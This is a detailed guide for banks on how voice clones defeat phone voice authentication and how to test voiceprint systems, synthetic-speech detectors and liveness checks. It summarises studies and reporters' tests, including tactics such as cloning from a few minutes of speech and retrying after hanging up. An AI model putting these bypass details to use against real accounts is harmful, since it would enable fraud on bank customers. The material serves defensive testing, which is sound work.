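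An attacker who changes the clone between attempts can do better than in these examples. A reporter who tested Lloyds Bank failed several times and got in only after adjusting his clone. A bank should therefore limit failed attempts per account over days or weeks, because a caller may be able to get around a limit of three per call by hanging up and ringing again.

### The verifier and the enrolment also matter

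Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026), in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, tested clones against a commercial product for forensic voice comparison. They recorded one German man over three days and used one or two of the recordings to make 30 clones with each of two generators. They compared the clones with the four remaining recordings, first separately and then combined into one reference.

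| Clones accepted as the speaker | Each recording separately | Four recordings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0% | 50% |
| Generator B | 10% | 100% |

Across all 300 comparisons, the product accepted 19% of the clones, but none of the four conditions had a rate close to that. The large difference between the columns should worry banks, because many of them also combine several recordings into one voiceprint. Enrolling more speech usually makes a voiceprint more reliable for the genuine customer, but here it seems to have made the product more likely to accept clones too. The test used only one speaker, so it can't show how general the effect is. Roegner and colleagues also found that when two clones were made from identical material, the product could accept one and reject the other.

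A voiceprint system's error rate also depends on the speech it was trained on. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, studied 1,168 Japanese voice actors using a threshold based on real speech. With a model trained mainly on English, 32% of one generator's clones fell below the threshold for the actor they imitated. The same model wrongly matched about half of the clones of people outside the group to one of the actors. A model trained on Japanese voice actors reduced those wrong matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Kato was searching a large group for the best match, which is harder than checking one claimed identity, and trained actors are unusual speakers. Even so, a bank should ask its supplier which languages and accents a quoted error rate is based on.

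### Reporters who called their own accounts

The laboratory studies did not test systems in service, but journalists have. In February 2023 Joseph Cox described his test of Lloyds Bank in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He used a free service to clone his voice from about five minutes of recorded speech. The bank asked for his date of birth as well as the passphrase. After several failures, he reached his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers. Lloyds replied that it was aware of synthetic voices, was deploying countermeasures, and had not seen anyone use a synthetic voice to defraud its customers.

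A reporter for Guardian Australia repeated the experiment in March 2023 on Centrelink, the Australian government's social security service. He used four minutes of speech and got into his own account, as Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* says callers enter a customer number when they enrol, so an attacker would probably need that number too.

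Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the Guardian did not reveal how many attempts the reporter made. Services Australia said on its website that the system included liveness detection. Nuance, which supplied the system, referred the newspaper to a blog post claiming 86% to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. The Australian Taxation Office also uses Nuance's technology, and says on its *Voice authentication* page that it makes it "very difficult for someone else to mimic your voiceprint".

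In April 2023, Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern used a voice clone to get past Chase's voice check and reach a representative, according to FutureParty, a newsletter. She gained less access than Cox, since she would still have had to get past an employee to reach the account. FutureParty's summary does not include the other details she supplied or the bank's reply. FS-ISAC later used her test to illustrate the risk to banks that allow voice authentication "without additional measures".

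In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (BBC, November 2024), Vahl tested two banks with a clone of her own voice made from a radio interview. Santander's system recognised her registered phone number, asked for the passphrase, accepted the clone and asked why she was calling. She also used the clone to get into her Halifax account. She first played it through studio speakers and later, from her kitchen, through an ordinary iPad, which also worked.

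Vahl acknowledges that a thief would have needed her unlocked phone to do the same. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, which it called "one element" of its security. Halifax called voice ID an "optional security measure" and said its layered approach provided the right protection. Halifax belongs to the same banking group as Lloyds, which had given Vice nearly the same answer 21 months earlier.

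AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'* retells a later test in which Amanda Hoover of Business Insider used a synthetic version of her voice to give a human bank agent her debit card number and the last four digits of her Social Security number. She obtained her balance but failed to change her PIN or email address. The article mentions no voiceprint check, so the test mainly shows what a caller with stolen details can get from this bank. It also shows that a bank can limit the damage by refusing some changes over the phone.

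### How much one success can prove

Each of these successes shows that a clone can get past the system in question, but none gives a bypass rate. If someone makes only one attempt and it succeeds, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Cox's failures, whose number he didn't report, rule out a rate near 100% for his first clones but don't narrow the range much further. Editors are also less likely to publish a story in which the bank's system worked.

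The reporters had advantages that a criminal may lack. They could record themselves in good conditions, they knew their own account details, and Vahl had the registered phone. But they were amateurs with free or borrowed tools, and a fraudster with a list of a thousand customers can move on to another whenever a voice proves difficult.

Nobody reported moving money with the access they gained, but balances and recent transactions are useful to a criminal who plans to phone the customer and pose as the bank. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted such a caller because he knew about transactions on her account. A bank that counts only the payments a clone can authorise will therefore underestimate the harm.

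### The case made by banks and vendors

Lloyds, Halifax and Santander all argued that voice ID is more secure than checks based on personal knowledge, but none gave a bypass rate to support the comparison. The banks may be right about fraudsters who don't use clones. Vice judged in 2023 that most consumers were probably better off with voice ID, though perhaps not public figures.

Their statements that they had seen no fraud carry some weight, because customers complain when money disappears. But a caller who only listens to the balance and uses it in a later scam may go unnoticed.

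Pindrop sells fraud detection to call centres. In 2023, the NZ Herald reported that its chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, had said the centres it monitored typically received 1,000 to 10,000 fraudulent calls a year, and that fake voices accounted for only "a handful". This was evidence that attacks were still rare, but it is more than three years old and covers only the fake voices that Pindrop noticed.

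Vendors' published figures mostly concern synthetic-speech detectors. Pindrop reported 99% detection in laboratory tests on 11 million samples, according to Biometric Update's *Audio cloning can take over a phone call in real time*. Even at face value, the range that Nuance gave the Guardian makes a large difference when callers can retry. If the voiceprint check accepts every clone and only the detector can stop them, a 14% miss rate would let through at least one of three independent attempts 36% of the time, and a 1% miss rate would do so 3% of the time. The reporter's success at Centrelink would be unsurprising at the first rate but lucky at the second.

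In May 2023 the chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee (2023) wrote to six large banks to ask, among other things, how often they reviewed their voice systems and how they were addressing AI. Two months later he and three other senators told the federal consumer regulator that the replies showed no "uniform and robust approach" to such threats, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2023).

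### Running a test on your own system

A bank can get the missing figure by cloning the voices of staff or volunteers, with their written consent, and using the clones to call its own system. The consent should cover the voiceprint, the clones and the date on which the testers will delete both. Regulators may require such consent. The Swiss data protection commissioner, FDPIC (2025), ordered the bank PostFinance to obtain customers' express consent before creating voiceprints, a ruling that PostFinance has appealed.

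The volunteers should resemble the customers in age, sex, accent and language, and they should enrol in the usual way. The number of volunteers matters more than the number of clones. If a bank tests clones of 50 people and the system rejects them all, clones of up to about 6% of customers could still pass. To claim that the figure is less than 1%, the bank would need to test clones of about 300 people, and the system would have to reject them all. Making a hundred clones of each of the original 50 people would add much less information, because the voices would be the same.

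The test should also vary the amount of speech used to make each clone. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* offers a useful pattern, with clones made from one sentence, 16 sentences, all the available speech, and a recording of the same sentence the clone would say. The last condition matters to a bank with a fixed passphrase because it represents an attacker who has recorded the customer saying the passphrase.

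Testers should use both text-to-speech and voice conversion, and include generators released after the supplier's last software update. They should report the results for each generator separately. The average of Hong and colleagues' three bypass rates is 61%. Adding three obsolete generators whose clones never got past the system would halve that average to about 30% without making the system any safer.

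Test calls should go over the landlines and mobile networks that customers use, and reach either the live system or an exact copy with the same settings. Scoring audio files in a laboratory is quicker and can help with a first comparison of products, but it leaves out the telephone channel and any checks the bank applies to the call.

The test must use the same threshold as the live system. If the bank uses a stricter one for large payments, it should test that as well. If it keeps the raw scores, it can work out afterwards how the results would have differed with another threshold. The volunteers should also call as themselves, over the same lines, on different days and in different moods, so that the bank can estimate how often that threshold would reject genuine customers.

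Testing with calm, repeated readings would understate how often a strict threshold rejects genuine customers. Kato cites an experiment in which ten voice actors performed five character styles. A verification model's equal error rate was 2.60% when it compared recordings in the same style and 25.10% across styles. Customers rarely put on character voices, but they may sound different when they are ill, upset or in a hurry.

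Finally, testers should follow each call to its end and use every retry the bank permits. For each generator, they should report the share of clones the system accepted, the share of volunteers with at least one accepted clone, and what the caller could see or do afterwards. If a detector runs alongside the voiceprint check, they should record its decisions separately so the bank can tell which of the two stopped a clone. They should also include the test date and software version, because the results go out of date when the supplier changes the model or a better generator appears.

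## Choosing and testing a detector of synthetic speech

A bank can add a synthetic-speech detector to catch clones that its voiceprint system would accept. The detector scores each recording for signs of synthesis and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. It can err by flagging a genuine human voice (a false alarm) or by letting synthetic speech through (a miss). Published error rates range from below 1% to no better than guessing, and much of that variation reflects how closely the test resembled the detector's training data.

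### What detectors look for

In the oldest type of detector, engineers choose what to measure. The software cuts speech into slices of a few hundredths of a second and records how the energy in each slice is spread across frequencies. A classifier then compares these measurements with the patterns of human and synthetic speech. Early researchers also measured phase, rhythm and intonation, according to *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025). Such a detector can find only flaws that show up in the chosen measurements.

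Another family of detectors takes the raw waveform as input, and a neural network learns what to measure. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used designs. RawNet2 passes four seconds of sound through a bank of 20 filters and examines how the output changes over time. AASIST builds on RawNet2 and also relates patterns at particular frequencies to patterns at particular moments, so it can detect combinations that look harmless separately.

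The newest family of detectors starts from a large model that has already learned the general structure of speech. Developers add a classifier and train it on labelled examples of human and synthetic speech. They hope that the model's earlier training will reduce the number of labelled examples needed to detect fakes. Hong and colleagues, whose bypass tests the previous section described, used XLS-R, a model trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages.

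Hong and colleagues compared all three detector families on Mandarin speech. They trained and tested each detector on output from the same three generators, but used different speakers for training and testing.

| Detector | What it works from | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFCC + GMM | Hand-made spectral features | 12.43% |
| ResNet34 | A spectrogram, read by a neural network | 3.21% |
| RawNet2 | Raw waveform | 2.14% |
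| AASIST | Raw waveform | 1.37% |
| XLS-R + AASIST | Large pretrained speech model | 0.83% |

The ranking is a reasonable guide to which design to prefer, but the error rates don't reliably predict how well a detector would perform on a bank's calls, because an attacker can use a speech generator that the detector wasn't trained on.

### What happens with an unfamiliar generator

When Hong and colleagues then tested their best detector on a set that included speech from eight newer text-to-speech systems, its equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84%. The estimate is rough because the set had only 326 clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic. If the clips were independent, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, but it is probably wider because a detector's errors tend to cluster by generator. Even 18%, the low end of the seven-point margin, would be more than 20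 times the original rate.

A change of language reduced accuracy much less. The same detector, trained only on Mandarin fakes, had error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from 2021. Those sets contain speech from older generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it suggests that a Mandarin-trained detector can be useful in English.

Background noise caused many more errors, but changing the training data prevented most of them. When the researchers added noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the error rate rose to 16.24%. Training with artificially distorted recordings cut it to 2.55% and also lowered the error rate on clean speech from 0.83% to 0.53%. New speech generators are harder to prepare for, because developers can't train a detector on the output of a system that doesn't exist yet.

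Detectors fail on new generators because they can learn any consistent difference between the real and synthetic recordings used to train them. Many generators use a vocoder, the component that turns predicted acoustic features into a waveform, and vocoders leave traces. A detector that learns those traces can score almost perfectly without learning anything that all synthetic speech has in common. Hong and colleagues found that many of the failures they inspected involved high-quality generators of a newer type, whose speech had natural rhythm and breathing and lacked the familiar traces.

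Some differences between real and fake recordings have nothing to do with synthesis. If the fakes in a collection have shorter silences, for example, a detector can learn to measure silence. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that some detectors rely on high-frequency traces that noise and compression easily remove. A traditional phone line would also remove them.

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) found that a very simple classifier attached to general-purpose models not adapted to fakes scored nearly as well as specialised detectors on standard tests. A specialised detector's high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that it has learned much about how fakes are made.

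### The ASVspoof 5 results

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams run their detectors on the same recordings. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams in the latest challenge. The organisers drew on audiobook readings that almost 2,000 people recorded on their own equipment, whereas earlier challenges used about 100 speakers in a studio. The test contained 16 types of attack, none of which appeared in the training data.

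RawNet2 and AASIST had error rates of 2.14% and 1.37% in Hong and colleagues' test, but 36.04% and 29.12% here. The best entry that used only the official training data had an error rate of 8.61%. Where the rules allowed outside data and large pretrained models, the best entry had a rate of 2.59%. Deliberately altered audio can also defeat detectors, and entries were generally worse at detecting it than ordinary synthetic speech.

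An old method that joins together pieces of recorded speech was the hardest attack to detect for teams restricted to the official data, but among the easiest for teams with pretrained models. A bank's test should therefore include some older generators, since a detector that catches this year's may still miss one from ten years ago.

After the challenge, the organisers asked leading teams to run the same detectors on other collections, and four teams agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips.

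| Test set | Lowest equal error rate of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 12.30% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.27% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.63% | 14.87% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85% | 14.71% |

In-the-Wild consists of real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video sites. The other collections contain older fakes than ASVspoof 5, yet the detectors did worse on them. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the detectors had adapted too closely to one dataset. If fakes were simply getting harder to detect each year, the older sets should have been easier.

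More varied training data helps, but a detector can still do badly on some test data. The organisers trained one detector on different combinations of their own datasets and tested it on 14 collections. The best combination gave an average error rate of 11.03%, but rates on individual collections ranged from 1.55% to 25.88%. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, also credit varied, balanced training data more than a new design for their lead over other public systems on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard.

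### Why the threshold matters as much as the ranking

An equal error rate is measured at a threshold that testers choose after seeing the right answers, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. The ASVspoof 5 entry with the lowest equal error rate, 2.59%, would have accepted every fake at the organisers' preset threshold. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the threshold was set for a different scale and fell below all of them. Converting the scores to the expected scale largely fixed the problem, so the fault was in the set-up rather than the detector.

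Even at a well-set threshold, a detector's error rates can differ greatly from its equal error rate. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that had an equal error rate of 3.8% on most of the ASVspoof 5 test data. When they limited false alarms to 1%, it missed 33.8% of the fakes. A bank that relied only on the equal error rate would expect the detector to catch about 96% of fakes at this setting, rather than about 66%.

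### Speech from real use

Delgado and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also ran the published test that comes closest to a bank's situation. They asked 80 people in several countries to play customers and fraudsters in calls to call-centre agents. The fraudsters chose which text-to-speech systems to use, ten in all, and either fed the fake speech directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. These figures are averages of the detector's results after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech.

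The calls were role-play and the fraudsters had no money at stake, but the calls included real handsets, real networks and improvised conversation, which most test sets leave out. The researchers had trained the detector partly on fakes sent through phone calls, and this mattered more than model size. A model with 3.6 million parameters that had trained on these fakes beat models with about 317 million that had not.

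Simulated phone compression reduces a detector's accuracy less than an unfamiliar speech generator does. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. The rate ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across compression methods and was highest on heavily compressed, phone-quality sound. It varied more across attacks, from 0.48% to 7.74%.

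Compression can also make a detector mistake genuine speech for synthetic speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) traced its detector's poor result on ASVspoof 5 almost entirely to false alarms on compressed genuine speech, though the detector caught nearly every fake. The risk is greater with neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and reconstruct speech. Some speech generators use the same kind of network, so real and fake voices may pass through similar software. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that most of the codecs it studied caused errors mainly on genuine speech. A bank whose customers call through internet apps should check for these errors, because customers with the worst connections may get the most false alarms.

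Fakes that people have circulated are harder to detect than those in most laboratory test sets. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of such fakes from social media, detection services and the public. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that on this collection, open-source detectors scored about half as high as usual at telling real from fake, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The fakes date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well the products on sale now perform.

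### Commercial products on a shared test

The broadest comparison of current products is a leaderboard published by Podonos, a voice AI company. Its test contains 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic, from about 25 generators. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the full results from 29 October in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, which ranked first.

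Thirteen of the 28 systems scored at least 95%, up from two of eight in May. Most of the free, open-source detectors did little better than guessing. The lower-ranked commercial products made very different kinds of mistakes.

| Product | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed | Clips refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
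| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |

Pindrop's result is well below its own laboratory figure of 99%, but this test has no telephone audio. Podonos has released phone-compressed versions of the clips, but no results for them had appeared when Selvarajan and colleagues reported.

The near-perfect scores at the top of the leaderboard also call for some caution. Podonos keeps the answers private, but most vendors now run their detectors on the clips themselves and submit a file of predictions. They see their result before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may never appear. The genuine clips all come from three well-known public collections of read speech. A detector trained on those collections could recognise the genuine half of the test without being good at spotting fakes, and it would lose that advantage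 on a customer's call. None of this shows that any vendor's score is wrong, and the leaderboard is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a bank still has to test the products on its own phone lines.

### Scoring verification and detection together

A caller has to pass both the voiceprint check and the detector, so a bank needs to know how the two perform together. Suppose the voiceprint check accepts 60% of clones and the detector misses 10%. If the errors were independent, 6% of clones would pass both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if the clones that best imitate the customer also sound the most natural. The bank can measure the actual figure only by running the same clones through both checks.

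ASVspoof 5 scored combined systems with a weighted sum of three error rates (its papers call the rejection of genuine speech a "miss", the reverse of the usage here):

$$\text{cost} = 1.58\,P_{\text{customer rejected}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{ordinary impostor accepted}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{clone accepted}}$$

Lower scores are better. The weights follow from the organisers' assumptions that 5% of attempts are clones, just under 1% are ordinary impostors, and accepting either is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer. The speaker-verification system alone scored 0.687. Adding a weak detector, the standard AASIST, improved that only to 0.681. The best entry combining speaker verification with a detector scored 0.076.

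A bank should replace those assumptions with its own, because different assumptions can reverse the ranking. Take two systems that each accept 1% of ordinary impostors. System X rejects 5% of customers and accepts 20% of clones. System Y rejects 12% of customers and accepts 5% of clones. With the organisers' weights, Y scores 0.23 and X scores 0.25, so Y wins, since lower is better. If only one attempt in 10,000 is a clone and the other assumptions stay the same, X wins with 0.53 against Y's 1.25, because Y rejects many more customers to stop very few additional clones. A bank that thinks a successful clone does far more harm than ten rejected customers might still prefer Y.

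### A guarantee for generators you can sample

The results so far all come from particular test sets. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting an upper limit on how often a detector will miss speech from a given generator. The method also limits the chance that this upper limit is too low.

Let *Z* be the probability of being genuine that the detector assigns to a synthetic clip. The detector misses the clip if *Z* is above one half. For any positive number *t*,

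$$P\left(Z > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t\left(Z-\frac{1}{2}\right)}\right]$$

The quantity inside the brackets is above 1 for every missed clip and above 0 for every other clip, so its average can't be smaller than the share of misses. Nobody knows the true average, so the tester estimates it. The tester generates *k* batches of *n* clips, averages the quantity within each batch, takes the largest of those averages, and divides it by a safety factor δ between 0 and 1. The chance that the result is still below the true average is at most

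$$\left(\frac{1}{1+n(1-\delta)^2/c^2}\right)^{k}$$

where *c* measures how widely the quantity varies relative to its average. More clips and more batches make an error less likely.

The researchers applied this to a detector trained on a wide mix of public datasets. For six text-to-speech generators, the limits on the miss rate ranged from 13.5% to 52.4%. After further training on a sample of each generator's output, the limits fell to between 5.8% and 26.6%. In a separate test of voice cloning, the average limit was 41.7% for one system and 1.5% for another, whose speech was already in the detector's training data.

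The guarantee assumes that the test clips are independent samples of what attackers will send, with the same generator, similar sentences and similar settings, and that they go through a phone line if the attackers' clips will. The method can cover a generator that the detector wasn't trained on, provided the tester can get hold of it. It also relies on an approximation to estimate *c*. A high limit can mean either that the detector is weak or that the limit is loose, and Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to tell which. With background noise, for example, the method could put the chance of error below 5% for fewer than half of the 300 clips tested.

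Most buyers would do better to simply count how many synthetic clips the detector misses. Anyone who can generate enough clips for this method can do that. The researchers used 130,000 clips for one generator. If a detector missed 10% of that many independent clips, the usual margin of error would be less than 0.2 percentage points. Counting relies on the same assumption about what attackers will send, and is much easier to explain to an auditor.

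### Why most alarms will be false

Laboratory test sets often contain at least as many fakes as real recordings, but most calls to a bank are genuine. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 calls use synthetic speech, and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the 10 but also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 genuine callers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

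In general, if a share π of calls is synthetic, the detector catches a share *d* of those, and its false alarm rate is *f*, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Detector | Synthetic calls caught, of 10 | Genuine callers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 76.3% detection, 1% false alarms (Delgado and colleagues, loudspeaker) | 7.6 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
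| 24.84% for both errors (Hong and colleagues, new generators) | 7.5 | about 24,800 | 0.03% |
| 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9.5 | about 10 | 49% |

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Improving detection from 76.3% to 95% hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% raises that share from under 1% to about half. The detector would flag a quarter of all customers at the error rate Hong and colleagues found with new generators, and a call centre would have to switch it off.

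The assumed rate of 10 synthetic calls in 100,000 is only an illustration, and a bank's true rate will change over time. If a gang targeted the bank and synthetic calls rose to 1,000 in 100,000, about half of the alarms from the first detector in the table would be correct. A sudden rise in alarms is therefore useful evidence of an attack, even when individual alarms are too unreliable to be useful alone.

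### What an alarm should trigger

When more than 99% of alarms are false, an alarm is reason enough for an extra check that takes a genuine customer a minute or two, but not for accusing the caller or freezing the account. The check should not depend on the voice. The agent could ring back on the number already on file, or ask the customer to approve the request on a registered device. Asking the agent to listen more carefully would add little, since people in the listening experiment described earlier were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-generated speech.

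The bank has to budget for checking alarms. At five minutes per check, 1,000 false alarms would take more than 80 hours of staff time for every 100,000 calls. The bank can reduce this time by acting on alarms only when the caller asks for something risky, such as a new payee or a change of phone number. If 2,000 of the 100,000 calls involve such a request, and 8 of the 10 synthetic calls are among them, the 95% detector would raise about 28 alarms that needed action, of which seven or eight would be correct.

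Agents should know how often the alarm is wrong. Otherwise they may treat honest customers as criminals, or start to ignore the alarm after too many false ones. The detector will also sometimes correctly flag synthetic speech from a genuine customer, such as someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a device with a synthetic voice. The bank should record this on the account and agree another way to verify that customer.

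The bank should keep its other checks even when the detector flags nothing. A detector that misses a quarter of the fakes from a new generator gives little reason to approve a large transfer without calling the customer back. If the bank skips that call whenever the detector flags nothing, an attacker who gets past the detector will face weaker checks than before the bank bought it.

### Questions for a vendor

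Before buying a detector, a bank can measure false alarms by running it silently on a few weeks of its own calls. Nearly all of those calls will be genuine, so the share flagged will be close to the false alarm rate. The bank can measure misses by running the detector on the clones of consenting volunteers' voices that it made to test the voiceprint system. These questions cover what the bank can't easily find out for itself and help it judge the vendor's figures.

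- What are the false alarm and miss rates at the threshold we would use? An accuracy figure or an equal error rate doesn't answer this. The vendor should also say who sets the threshold and whether an update can move it.
- How many genuine calls is the false alarm rate based on? To show that it is below 0.01%, a vendor would need about 30,000 independent genuine calls without a single false alarm.
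- Which generators did you test that the detector had not trained on, and when did they come out? The vendor should give a separate miss rate for each one.
- Did the test audio go through real phone calls, both injected and played from a loudspeaker? If the vendor only simulated phone compression, the bank should expect worse results.
- How much speech does the detector need, and what happens when it gets less? In the Podonos test, Reality Defender refused every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. The bank needs to know whether a refused clip counts as a pass.
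- How do false alarms vary with language, accent, age, handset and line quality? A rate of 1% overall could be 10% for customers on poor connections.
- Who ran the test, who held the answers, and could you have withheld the result?
- How soon after a new generator appears do you retrain, and how do you check that the new version still catches the old ones? The contract should let the bank repeat its own tests after every update and go back to the previous version if the results are worse.

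## Checking that a live person is speaking

A liveness check tests whether a person is speaking live, so it can catch replayed recordings that a synthetic-speech detector accepts as human. It does not establish who is speaking. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues consider such checks ineffective in principle against live voice conversion (*PITCH*, 2024). Hao, Gupta and colleagues add that an attacker can speak into the phone to satisfy the check while sending a cloned voice over the call (*Ultrasound Watermark*, 2026).

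Vendors use the term "liveness detection" loosely. Pindrop's *ftc voice cloning challenge winner* applies it to a synthetic-speech detector, which the company trained on more than 120 text-to-speech and cloning systems to tell machine-generated speech from human speech. A buyer should ask whether a product looks for signs of synthetic speech or of a live person, and whether the vendor has tested it on replayed recordings.

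### Random phrases

The simplest liveness check asks the caller to repeat words that the bank has just chosen at random. Temoshok and colleagues count such a challenge as protection against replay, because an old recording will not contain the right answer. The bank has to choose from a large pool of phrases. If it uses only 50 and an attacker has recordings of the customer saying five of them, a replay will work on one call in ten.

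Asking a speaker to repeat a random phrase does very little against voice clones, because cloning software can produce any sentence. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of live face swaps on video, similarly concludes that random gestures make simple replay harder but don't stop an attacker from generating a response on the spot. In 108 live sessions, gestures improved detection overall, but some gave little or no benefit.

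Response time was a weak clue in the same study. Comparing the response times of one attack session and one genuine session would identify the attack about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difference in response times was the delay added by the attacker's software, which faster equipment would shorten.

### Sounds that cloning systems reproduce badly

A challenge-response test asks the caller for a sound or action that is easy for a person but hard for cloning software. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed this for suspicious calls. According to *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), the caller has one second to respond. The software then checks that the response sounds real, that the caller did the requested task, and that the voice is the same as before the challenge. Without the last check, a caller could switch the clone off for the task and back on afterward.

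Mittal and colleagues tested 20 such challenges. They recorded 100 people reading sentences normally and while doing things like whispering or cupping a hand over the mouth, which gave them 18,600 genuine recordings. They then used a voice conversion program called FreeVC to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, producing about 1.6 million clones. A program scored every recording for damage:

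$$M=\frac{1}{3}\left[(1-C)+W+\left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

*C* is 1 if the software detects the requested task and 0 if it doesn't, *W* is the share of the words' information that was lost, and *R* is an estimated quality rating out of 5. A clone that fails the task, loses 30% of the information and has a quality rating of 3.5 scores 0.53. A genuine recording that performs the task, loses 6% and has a rating of 4 scores 0.09. The researchers treated anything above 0.25 as fake. Failing the task alone adds 0.33, so a genuine caller who misunderstands the instruction is classed as fake however natural he sounds.

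On ordinary speech, the score ranked a clone as more damaged than a genuine recording only 56% of the time. On the ten best challenges, it did so 88.7% of the time on average. The other ten, including clapping, coughing and imitating an accent, had too little effect to be useful.

Human judges then worked on a smaller and harder set, half of it genuine. Its clones sounded natural and closely matched the target's voice.

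| Challenge | Machine ranks clone as worse (full set) | People alone, accuracy | People shown the machine's verdict | Machine overrides people when more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 56% | 52.2% | 66.7% | 88.4% |
| Speaking softly | 71% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Whispering | 92% | 69.6% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| Foreign words | 97% | 58.5% | 71.3% | 85.4% |
| Cupped hand over mouth | 97% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
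| Speaking over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Overall, people were right 72.6% of the time alone, 79.4% after seeing the machine's verdict, and 84.5% when the machine could override them. The machine alone was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any arrangement that included people. Judges switched to the right answer in 45.4% of cases where they were wrong and the machine was right, and to the wrong answer in 29.8% of cases where they were right and the machine was wrong.

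Mittal and colleagues still prefer to keep people in control, partly because hanging up on a genuine customer can't be undone. A bank could get the benefits of both people and software by letting the software's score trigger a call-back and having the agent explain the task.

When the machine could override people, accuracy on ordinary speech was 88.4%, higher than the average of about 84% for the ten challenges. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the table. The clones of ordinary speech in the smaller set may have been unusually easy for the machine to detect. Either way, the improvement can't all be due to the challenges.

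### Evidence from the speaker's body

Researchers have built several checks that rely on a loudspeaker having no lungs, throat or jaw. One detects the small bursts of breath that hit a microphone when a person says sounds such as "p" and "b". VoicePop, the best-known system of this kind, had a reported accuracy of 93.5% in detecting replayed recordings, according to *SyntheticPop* (2025).

VoicePop's designers did not build it to detect synthetic speech, and it seems to do so badly. In *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) re-created VoicePop and tested it on a standard collection of synthetic speech, where it was right 69.29% of the time. The evaluation set had 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fakes, so a program that labelled every clip fake would have been right about 90% of the time.

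Other systems send out a signal and measure how the speaker's body reflects it. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) used an inaudible 20-kilohertz tone. Accuracy with a single microphone fell from 89.55% at 20 centimetres to 41.87% at one metre. An array of microphones that could focus on sound from the speaker's direction kept accuracy above 98% at every distance. Only one person took part in that test, saying three sentences ten times at each distance.

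*VoxAnchor* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a small radar to measure throat vibrations and compared them with the recorded sound. With 21 volunteers sitting 25 centimetres from the radar, the equal error rate was 1.7%. The system accepted fewer than 5% of recordings replayed through a loudspeaker and almost no text-to-speech.

Performance depended heavily on where the speaker was. In the harder task of spotting altered words, the error rate was below 5% at distances up to half a metre but above 30% at one metre. It reached 40.8% when the speaker was 60 degrees off to one side. Vigorous arm gestures raised it to 22.8% and loud background noise to 17.3%.

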